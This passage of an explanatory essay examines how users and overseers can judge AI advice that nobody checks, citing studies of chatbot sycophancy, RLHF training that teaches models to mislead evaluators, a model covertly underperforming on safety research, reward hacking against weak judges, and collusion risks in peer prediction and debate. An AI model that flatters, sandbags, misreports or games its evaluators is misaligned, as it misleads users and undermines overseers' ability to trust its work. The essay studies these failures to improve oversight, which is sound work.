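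It is harder to tell whether real audiences reward agreement because they take it as a sign of accuracy or because they enjoy it. Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared the language of US newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. They found that readers prefer newspapers that lean their way and that newspapers respond strongly to this preference. Either motive could produce that result. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, varied what more than 7,000 US voters believed about an outlet's bias, then measured their interest in a newsletter with its articles. Voters wanted the newsletter much less if they thought the outlet was biased against their side, but not if they thought the outlet favoured their side.

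This suggests that people care about confirmation as well as accuracy, although readers who cared only about accuracy might behave in much the same way. In the bypass example, an optimistic resident would expect a friendly slant to reduce a newspaper's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, compared with more than 10 for a hostile one. The distinction matters because better feedback reduces slant that newspapers adopt to seem accurate, but may do little about slant that readers enjoy.

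## AI advice on questions that nobody checks

Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same story for all its readers, a chatbot can agree with each user separately. Whether users can learn how much to trust it depends on what they later find out about its answers, which varies greatly from question to question.

### What people ask and what they find out later

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. Users wanted information or advice in 49% of the messages and wanted the chatbot to produce something, such as an email or a program, in 40%. The rest expressed views or feelings without asking for anything. Only 4.2% of the messages concerned programming, which probably understates how much people use AI for code, since many programmers work with other tools.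 When OpenAI published *From asking to doing* (2026), ChatGPT had more than a billion users, and asking for information or advice was still the largest category of use outside work.

These figures don't show how often users find out whether an answer was right. The table sorts some typical questions by the evidence that later becomes available.

| Question | Later evidence | What is wrong with it |
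|---|---|---|
| How do I make this program sort my files? | The user runs the program | Tests can miss faults |
| Will this company's sales rise next year? | The sales figures | They come a year later |
| Should I see a doctor about this pain? | How the pain develops, and a diagnosis if he goes | It depends on what he does, and he may recover anyway |
| Should I leave my partner? | How his life goes afterwards | He never sees how it would have gone otherwise |
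| Is it wrong to eat meat? | None that settles the question | There is no agreed test |

OpenAI estimates that health questions make up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that the answers can help patients decide whether to wait for an appointment or seek emergency care. If the chatbot sends someone to hospital, a doctor will soon check its advice, but a patient who is told to wait and then recovers can't tell whether the advice was sound or he was lucky. Suppose 10% of the people told to wait need treatment, but four in five of those recover without it. Only 2% then have a bad result, although the advice was wrong for 10%.

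Personal advice is even harder to check. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health (27% of these conversations), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%). Only 22% mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic can't see from the transcripts what people did next or how it turned out, so it lacks feedback on the advice too.

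Many people act on such advice anyway. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI model for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

### How people decide whom to trust without feedback

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) studied how people decide whether to rely on a computer model if they never learn whether it was right. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the model's and then gave a final answer.

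In the first experiment, 301 people worked through 20 cases on which most people feel confident. Each participant got advice from one of three models, which gave the usual human answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three were right 70% of the time. The models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. People whose model had always given the usual answer were more likely to switch to its advice than people whose model had done so in 40% of cases. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. They also relied on the model more in cases where it was wrong.

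These participants were in effect using their own opinions as feedback. But the usual human answer was wrong in six of the first 20 cases. A perfect model would therefore have agreed with it only 70% of the time, and the model that always agreed with it made the same six mistakes.

Whether agreement should raise or lower an advisor's reputation depends on what the receiver suspects. Suppose the receiver is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an honest advisor is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 66% of questions. An advisor who guessed would agree with him only 50% of the time, so if he suspects that she may be guessing, each agreement should raise her reputation. If he instead suspects that she may be repeating his own opinion, in which case she would always agree, each agreement multiplies the odds that she is honest by 0.66. Eleven agreements in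 a row should then lower her reputation from 50% to about 1%.

Lu and Yin's models had not seen the participants' answers, so it was more natural to suspect them of guessing than of flattery. A chatbot, however, can often infer from a question what the user hopes to hear. Someone who trusts a chatbot for agreeing with him, as participants trusted the models, will trust it more the more it flatters him.

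A little information about accuracy changed this behaviour. In the second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that their model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Those told 80% relied on the model more, by 0.39 standard deviations on one measure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect.

A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how confident participants were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model when they were confident lowered their reliance on it, but only if they had also been confident when they agreed with it. This evidence is weaker because Lu and Yin had to leave out about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

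### Learning from feedback is hard too

Even immediate and exact feedback may teach people less than the theory assumes. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or choose one of ten AI systems to answer for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and participants did not know how many. They found out after every decision whether the answer was correct, but the ten systems changed each time, so participants could learn only how common bad systems were.

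A randomly chosen system would be right 67.5% of the time if three systems were bad and 22.5% of the time if nine were. Someone who updated by Bayes' rule could tell these two cases apart with 99% confidence after only about ten or eleven delegated decisions. Yet participants' estimates of how many systems were bad barely improved. Their estimates were too high when there were three bad systems and too low when there were six or nine.

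People delegated less when more systems were bad, but still too often. Across the groups with no information about individual systems and those with a partial accuracy label, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad and about a third when nine were bad. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Some people also trusted the systems too little. A group of 30 who could see exactly which system was good delegated only 58% of their decisions.

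An unrepresentative set of checks can also mislead. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) let people practise finding errors in an AI system's judgements of hotel reviews, to help them learn when to rely on it. The system was wrong in four of the eight practice cases. In the experiment, which had 234 participants, the practice didn't improve people's sense of when to rely on the system, and they relied on it less.

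The calculated number of checks a receiver needs is therefore a best case. A receiver who learns as slowly as these participants would need many more than 156 checks to expose an advisor who lies in 10% of cases.

### Flattery and trust

Researchers call an AI model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on personal questions, which usually have no verifiable right answer. The models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

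One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases. The forum can be wrong, and the test included no posts whose writers it had cleared. The test therefore measures how often the models' answers excuse people whom others blame, not how well the models judge disputes overall.

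Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person the forum had blamed. In the other, 800 people discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot. The table compares people who got sycophantic responses with people who got critical ones.

| Effect of sycophantic responses | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
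| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

Participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the other one. So people did not recognise the flattery, and it raised the chatbot's reputation for honesty as well as making it more pleasant to use.

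These numbers may overstate the advantage of flattery over honesty. In the second experiment, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. An honest advisor would sometimes take the user's side, and people might like that advisor better than a chatbot that never does.

In the version published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments with 2,405 people and put the difference between models and humans at 49%. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the effect was no weaker when the chatbot used a neutral, machine-like tone or when participants knew the response came from an AI.

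*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, because one of its groups used a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People generally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (0.19 standard deviations). The effect is small, but it appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It seems to have come mainly from feeling understood, not from feeling more certain. Some users may therefore return to a flattering chatbot even if they don't think it is especially accurate, much as some readers may enjoy a slanted newspaper.

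### Training on approval

An AI model can learn to flatter people without wanting anything from them, because of how companies train it. Chatterji and colleagues describe two methods that reward a model for good answers. If developers know the right answer to a question, they can reward the model for giving it. Otherwise, they can train a second model to grade answers and reward the first for high grades. Developers often base these grades on what people say they prefer, so a model can get as much reward for a wrong answer that people like as for a right one. It is then under the same pressure to please as a newspaper whose readers never learn the truth.

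OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was so flattering that the company began to withdraw it after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had been misled by good results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

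Training on approval can also make errors harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's preferences.) People with limited time judged whether a model had answered questions about a long text correctly and whether its programs worked. The training didn't make the model right more often, but it made people accept its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. Some of its faulty programs passed every test people thought to run, so testing code reveals its errors only if the tests are good enough.

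In the earlier calculations, such training corresponds to a higher error rate in the receiver's feedback. Unlike an untrained liar, who has to hope that the checks miss her lies, this model had learned to produce errors that they were likely to miss.

### Comparing checkable and uncheckable questions

If training on approval causes sycophancy, models should flatter most where nobody can check the answer. Anthropic's figures partly fit this prediction. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Ethics, a separate category, did not stand out as these two did, although moral questions are at least as hard to check.

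Anthropic suggests that Claude is sycophantic more often about relationships partly because users push back more often. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of other conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But this six-point difference in pushback would raise the rate of sycophancy by only about half a point, so most of the gap must have another cause, such as users giving Claude only one side of a quarrel.

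Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to which answers are reliable. Chatterji and colleagues estimated satisfaction from each user's next message. Satisfied reactions were 2.7 times as common as dissatisfied ones for technical help, and more than seven times as common for self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection. This doesn't show that the technical answers were worse, because a user who runs a faulty program sees it fail and complains, while a user who gets bad advice about a friendship may thank the chatbot and never find out. A company that compared these ratings could conclude that its model was best at personal conversations, where its answers are hardest to check.

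The difference matters for ability as well as honesty. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If the paper is right, a user who has watched a model solve hard mathematical problems will tend to overestimate the quality of its advice on his marriage or his country's future.

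Checking more of the same kind of answers wouldn't correct this mistake. Suppose a user thinks there is a 75% chance that a model is honest about everything and a 25% chance that it is honest about questions he can check but flatters him on the rest. Both kinds of model would have the same record on the questions he can check, so even after the model writes him a thousand correct programs, he should still think there is a 25% chance that it flatters him on the rest.

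Models sometimes behave differently on different kinds of task without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research and didn't disclose it.

### Where the reputation models fit

In the theory, a biased advisor tells the truth for a while because she wants to be trusted later. A language model may have no such incentive. Its training has largely settled how it will respond to each question, so it resembles a commitment type, though it may be committed to flattery instead of honesty.

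Part of the argument about disappearing reputations still applies to such a model. If its rule produces a different record from an honest advisor's, a receiver who sees enough checked answers will find out. The rest doesn't apply because it assumes an advisor who notices that she is trusted and decides to exploit it. A model that training has made honest therefore has no reason to become dishonest just because its reputation is excellent. The prospect of losing users also won't deter a flattering model, unless it has acquired goals that depend on keeping them.

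The company behind the model does care about its future business, so it is a better match for the normal type. Its choice of what to train and release corresponds to the cook's effort. When users and the press noticed GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI had a reputation to protect and acted within days. But that flattery was crude enough to notice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people didn't recognise the flattery and were more willing to come back, which would reward a company for making its model worse. While a cook who slacks to save effort risks serving a bad meal, a company whose model flatters subtly may immediately please its users more.

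The theory also assumes that each receiver can see what happened to earlier ones. A chatbot user usually sees only his own conversations. Suppose he asks one question a day and can check a random 5% of the answers, with e = 10% as before. Over six months he makes about nine checks. If the model misleads him in 10% of cases, its reputation will typically fall only from 50% to about 43%. A million such users would make 50,000 checks a day, so together they would reach the 156 checks needed in less than five minutes.

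Users would have to pool their results, though, and their errors would have to be independent. If most of them believe the same myth about nutrition, a million checks against that belief will make an honest model look dishonest. Companies already collect user ratings on this scale. Ratings arrive quickly, but they only record whether the user liked the answer.

A new version of a model may also be a new type, as when a restaurant owner replaces the cook. ChatGPT ran on at least six different models in its first three years, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Chatterji and colleagues note that OpenAI also occasionally changes a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its standing instructions. Unlike a new cook, a new version can replace the old one for many millions of people at once. The name stays the same after some of these changes, so users may keep relying on a different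 model's record.

Replacing a model can also bring improvement. Anthropic used the patterns it had found in relationship conversations to train later versions of Claude. It then tested them on conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed about half as much sycophancy about relationships as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training, because many other things changed between the versions.

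A user would have trouble confirming such an improvement. Suppose the rate of sycophantic answers in ordinary conversations about relationships also fell by half, from 25% to 12.5%. Even a user who could recognise every sycophantic answer would need about 95 of these conversations to be 99% sure that the new version was better. At one conversation a week, that would take almost two years, and by then the company would probably have replaced that version too.

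## Substitutes for checking the answer

A user may need two years of conversations to notice that a model has improved, or may ask questions that no later event will settle. He then has to compare the model's advice with something other than the truth. He could audit a few answers thoroughly, ask other advisors or look for contradictions. All of these methods replace some of the missing evidence with an assumption, often about how advisors behave towards one another.

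### Random audits

A receiver who can't check every answer can announce that he will audit 5% of them, then choose which ones at random after the advisor has answered every question. Because audits are rare, he can afford expensive ones, such as paying a second doctor to examine a case from the beginning. If he also makes each audited answer count 20 times as much, the advisor's average gain or loss per answer is the same as if he checked everything.

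Random audits work only if the advisor can't guess which questions the receiver will draw. With e = 10%, a 5% audit rate deters a lie worth 1 if she loses at least 25 from a recorded mismatch. The advisor in the earlier example had 38 to lose, so this rate would deter her. Suppose the receiver asks equally many questions about listed shares and private ventures, but audits 9% of the answers about shares and 1% of those about ventures. He still audits 5% overall, but deterring a lie now requires a loss of about 14 for shares and 125 for ventures. With 38 to lose, she tells the truth about shares, which receive nine in ten of his audits, and lies about ventures.

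An advisor's accuracy on easy questions is also weak evidence of her ability to answer hard ones. Suppose 80% of questions are easy to audit and she is right about 95% of these. If the receiver audits only easy questions, he can conclude only that her overall accuracy is between 76% and 96%, because she may be wrong about every hard question or none. By auditing a hundred randomly chosen hard questions, he could usually estimate her accuracy on them to within ten percentage points. These audits may cost far more, though, and for some questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, no audit will produce an agreed answer.

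### Two advisors with the same information

When audits are impossible, a receiver can ask a second advisor. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) shows that the risk of contradiction can keep two advisors honest even if they have the same bias.

In Jain's example, the think tank earned 2 from reform 2 and 1 from reform 1, and the lawmaker adopted neither if he was too unsure which was good. Suppose he asks two such think tanks, which both know which reform is good and report separately. If they agree, he follows their advice. If they disagree, he can't tell which of them lied, so he adopts neither. When reform 1 is the good one, a think tank that falsely recommends reform 2 therefore gets nothing instead of 1 if the other is honest. Honesty is an equilibrium even if the lawmaker never learns which reform was good and never deals with them again.

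The threat works because the lawmaker has a response that both think tanks dislike, whatever they have learned. Atakan and colleagues call this a uniform punishment. They model experts who first choose what to investigate, and prove that a uniform punishment always exists for the investigation that serves the experts best. In our example, this investigation leads to the same recommendations as the rule a single think tank would commit to if it could. Each think tank then earns its commitment payoff, but the lawmaker gets only a third of what he would gain from full information.

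For other investigations, there may be no uniform punishment. In one of Atakan and colleagues' examples, the experts would stop reporting honestly if they knew the truth exactly, because the decision-maker's best response to the truth would give the experts their worst outcome in either state.

The lawmaker also has to keep the think tanks apart. If the second hears the first recommend reform 2, it can contradict the first and get nothing, or agree and get 2. It will agree, so the first can lie safely. Atakan and colleagues show that a decision-maker can still consult experts one after the other if he doesn't tell the second what the first said. But if the think tanks arrange beforehand to recommend reform 2 every time, they will never contradict each other. A lawmaker who suspects this should ignore them both.

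If the think tanks do separate research, they may contradict each other by accident. In this example, if each one's research is right with the same probability and their errors are independent, honesty is in their interest only when that probability is at least 79%. Shared errors would make contradictions rarer and honesty easier to enforce, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the advice was right.

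### Paying advisors to predict one another

A receiver can also pay one advisor according to what another says. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains why the receiver shouldn't just pay advisors for agreeing. In its example, retold here with assets, half of all assets are good. A good asset makes a favourable impression on an advisor 85% of the time, and a bad one 45% of the time. Even if an advisor's own impression is unfavourable, there is a 54% chance that the next advisor's will be favourable, so she would call the asset good if she earned a bonus for agreement.

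Their method, peer prediction, corrects for this. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to turn the first advisor's report into a forecast of a second advisor's report, then rewards the first advisor according to how accurate the forecast was. One suitable rule awards 130 + 100 × ln(p) points, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the second advisor's actual report.

| First advisor's report | Forecast chance that the second says "good" | Points if the second says "good" | Points if the second says "bad" |
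|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 71% | 96 | 6 |
| "Bad" | 54% | 68 | 53 |

If the first advisor has an unfavourable impression and expects the second to be honest, she can expect 61 points for saying "bad" and 54 for saying "good". If her impression is favourable, she can expect 70 for "good" and 63 for "bad". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the receiver's forecasts.

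The incentive is weak if she has other interests. She gains only 7 points by being honest about an unfavourable impression, so if she earned a $100 commission by calling the asset good, each point would have to be worth at least $14.50 to keep her honest. The largest payment would then be almost $1,400.

The advisors can also do better by ignoring the asset. If both always say "good", each gets 96 points, compared with an average of 67 when both are honest. This is an equilibrium too, because an advisor who expects the other to say "good" would get only 68 points for saying "bad". Always saying "bad" is another equilibrium, though each advisor then gets only 53 points.

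Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each advisor's partner at random after the reports are in, and making the advisors fund one another's payments so that they can't all gain by colluding. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a slight change to the method can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other, including the uninformative ones. The other equilibria still exist, but advisors have less reason to choose them.

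Honest assessment also takes work, and advisors may find an easier way to make their reports match. For example, they could call an asset good whenever its name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. Spot checks would expose this, so a receiver might combine them with peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) finds that, under its assumptions, a receiver who relies on spot checks alone needs no more of them, and often fewer, to make honesty the best choice. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that these assumptions already imply that peer prediction is worth nothing. Which assumptions are realistic probably depends on how easily advisors can find a shortcut that they all expect one another to use.

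In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a different scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, for which the receiver doesn't need to know how often good and bad assets make a favourable impression. He asks a large group of people for their own answers and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(share of people who give it ÷ average share that people predicted),

where the average is geometric. People also earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

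If the asset in the example is bad and everybody is honest, 55% of the group call it bad. These people expected 46% to say so, while the others expected only 29%, so the average prediction is 37.5%. Because "bad" is more common than predicted, it scores ln(0.55/0.375), or 0.38, while "good" scores −0.30. People can expect to score best by answering honestly because those who have an impression expect it to be more common than others do, so their own answer seems to them the one that the group is likely to underestimate.

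If everyone gives the same answer and expects this, each answer scores ln(1), which is zero. Honest people score higher on average, as long as the score for predictions has less weight than the score for answers. But if everyone swapped "good" and "bad", they would get the same scores as if they were honest, so the scores alone can't rule this out. The method also assumes that people start with the same beliefs. Like peer prediction, it rewards people for reporting what they believe, so it rewards a group for repeating a shared mistake.

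### Forecasts that resolve late or never

A forecaster who predicts the state of the world in 2060 may be dead before anyone can score her. In 2021, Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed reciprocal scoring for such cases. They divide forecasters into groups and score each forecaster by how close she comes to another group's typical forecast. If she thinks the others are trying to be accurate, her best guess about their forecast may be the same as her best guess about the event.

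*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of reciprocal scoring. The first randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, scoring against the truth or no scoring. Reciprocal scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than no scoring did. These forecasts were slightly less accurate than those scored against the truth, but the difference was not significant, and people spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored against the truth. The second study concerned an outcome that nobody could observe, so it shows how to use the method but not whether the forecasts were right.

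Reciprocal scoring discourages unusual insight. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a disaster but expects the other group to say 3% scores best by saying 3%. If both groups know of an obvious number, such as an official estimate, they can also agree on it without doing any research.

Another approach is to score forecasters on a proxy, something available sooner that tends to point the same way as the truth. A receiver interested in a company's value in 20 years might ask about its sales next year. The 2024 review notes that the first study's set-up was closer to proxy scoring than to full reciprocal scoring, so its good results mainly support scoring people against a reliable proxy. Those results don't show that next year's sales are a reliable proxy. A proxy that often points the wrong way is another noisy check, and an advisor who knows which questions are proxies can answer those honestly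 and slant the rest.

### Looking for contradictions

A receiver with only one advisor can still check the advisor's answers against one another. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed such consistency checks in 2023 for AI models whose answers no human can judge. If a model gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one of the answers is wrong.

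*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same idea to find mistakes that two models share. The researchers gave 15 models pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which is true. For example, a pair might be "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If a model accepts both, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing which statement is false. If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake.

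The check misses consistent mistakes. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they both also accept the true one. The check proves six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least one model rejected the true statement, so the models don't both contradict themselves. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the case.

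Training a model to be consistent could make its errors harder to detect, because it might remove the contradictions and leave the errors. An advisor who always reports the opposite of the truth would pass every consistency test.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to AI models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score is

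ln(probability after seeing its answer) − ln(probability before).

The expert gives an answer a high score if it helps predict what others say. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores because it only has to identify such answers. Someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who can't has more trouble predicting the right answer.

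Qiu and colleagues build on a theorem that if all the models share the same initial beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. They add that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided there are many models and experts and both groups are representative of the same population.

In a training experiment, rewarding answers with high peer prediction scores restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in earlier training that made it deceptive, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge of the answers worked less well. In separate tests, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100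 times.

However, in the experiment that produced the training scores, only one of the four answering models had instructions to deceive. The theorems also cover only a model that deceives on its own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Copies of one model might coordinate without communicating, because they respond to a question in the same way.

### Debate

A rival advisor can disagree with an answer and also explain what is wrong with it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI models argue for opposing answers while a human or a weaker model judges. They hoped that a false answer would have a flaw that the judge couldn't find alone but could recognise once the opponent pointed it out.

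Debate made human judges more accurate in recent experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate but fell by 1.3 points after a conversation with a single AI advisor that argued for the right answer only half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advisor brought no improvement. However, there were only two possible answers, so even after a debate people did only somewhat better than by guessing.

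AI judges had mixed results in the same study. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest an explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with a stronger model proposing an answer, a critic assessing it and a weaker model judging. The critic helped in three pairs, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

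Debate can also improve the feedback that companies use in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematical problems with a weaker model as the judge. With the judge alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But in early trials, the critic learned to win almost every argument by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words.

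These experiments all used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have measured whether debate helped. In programming, a critic can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can check that the program fails on it. When the debate is about whether someone should leave their partner, the judge may be unable to check any point in the argument, so the more persuasive side could win even if it is wrong.

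### When advisors make the same mistakes

Comparisons between advisors are much less useful if the advisors are wrong about the same things. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Gorbett and colleagues use the standard formula for how often both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each wrongly accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%.

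Several studies have found correlations of about this size or evidence of strong overlap.

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
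- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all got six of 46 science questions wrong. This sample is too small for firm conclusions.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent votes. For the panel of nine, this is 2.2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.5, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6.

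Choosing models from different companies is of limited help. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly.

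The formula shows why improving accuracy often reduces shared errors more than lowering the correlation does. In the example with 10% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates reduces them to 2%. The 2% figure assumes that the correlation stays the same as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so some of the gain may disappear.

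A receiver who can audit a few answers should therefore include some on which his advisors agree. In the worst case that Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but one could prove from contradictions alone only that at least 11% were. A random audit of 100 such claims would usually estimate the share that is false to within ten percentage points.

### What each method assumes

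| Method | What the receiver compares | Main assumptions | Defect of feedback it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Some answers with the truth | The truth is available at a price, and the advisor can't predict the audits | Unrepresentative checks; also rarity, if audited answers count for more |
| Cross-verification | Two advisors' reports | They have nearly the same information, can't coordinate and both dislike the response to a contradiction | Absence |
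| Peer prediction | One report with a forecast based on another | The receiver's forecasts are sound, and the other advisor is honest | Absence or delay |
| Bayesian truth serum | Answers with predictions of those answers | The group is large and shares the same initial beliefs | Absence or delay |
| Reciprocal scoring | A forecast with another group's forecasts | The other group is trying to be accurate | Absence or delay |
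| Proxy questions | A forecast with an earlier event | The earlier event points the same way as the final outcome | Delay |
| Consistency checks | One advisor's answers with each other | Mistakes lead to contradictions | Absence, in part |
| Debate | Arguments for and against an answer | The critic can find the flaw, and the judge can verify it | Error in the judge's own assessment |
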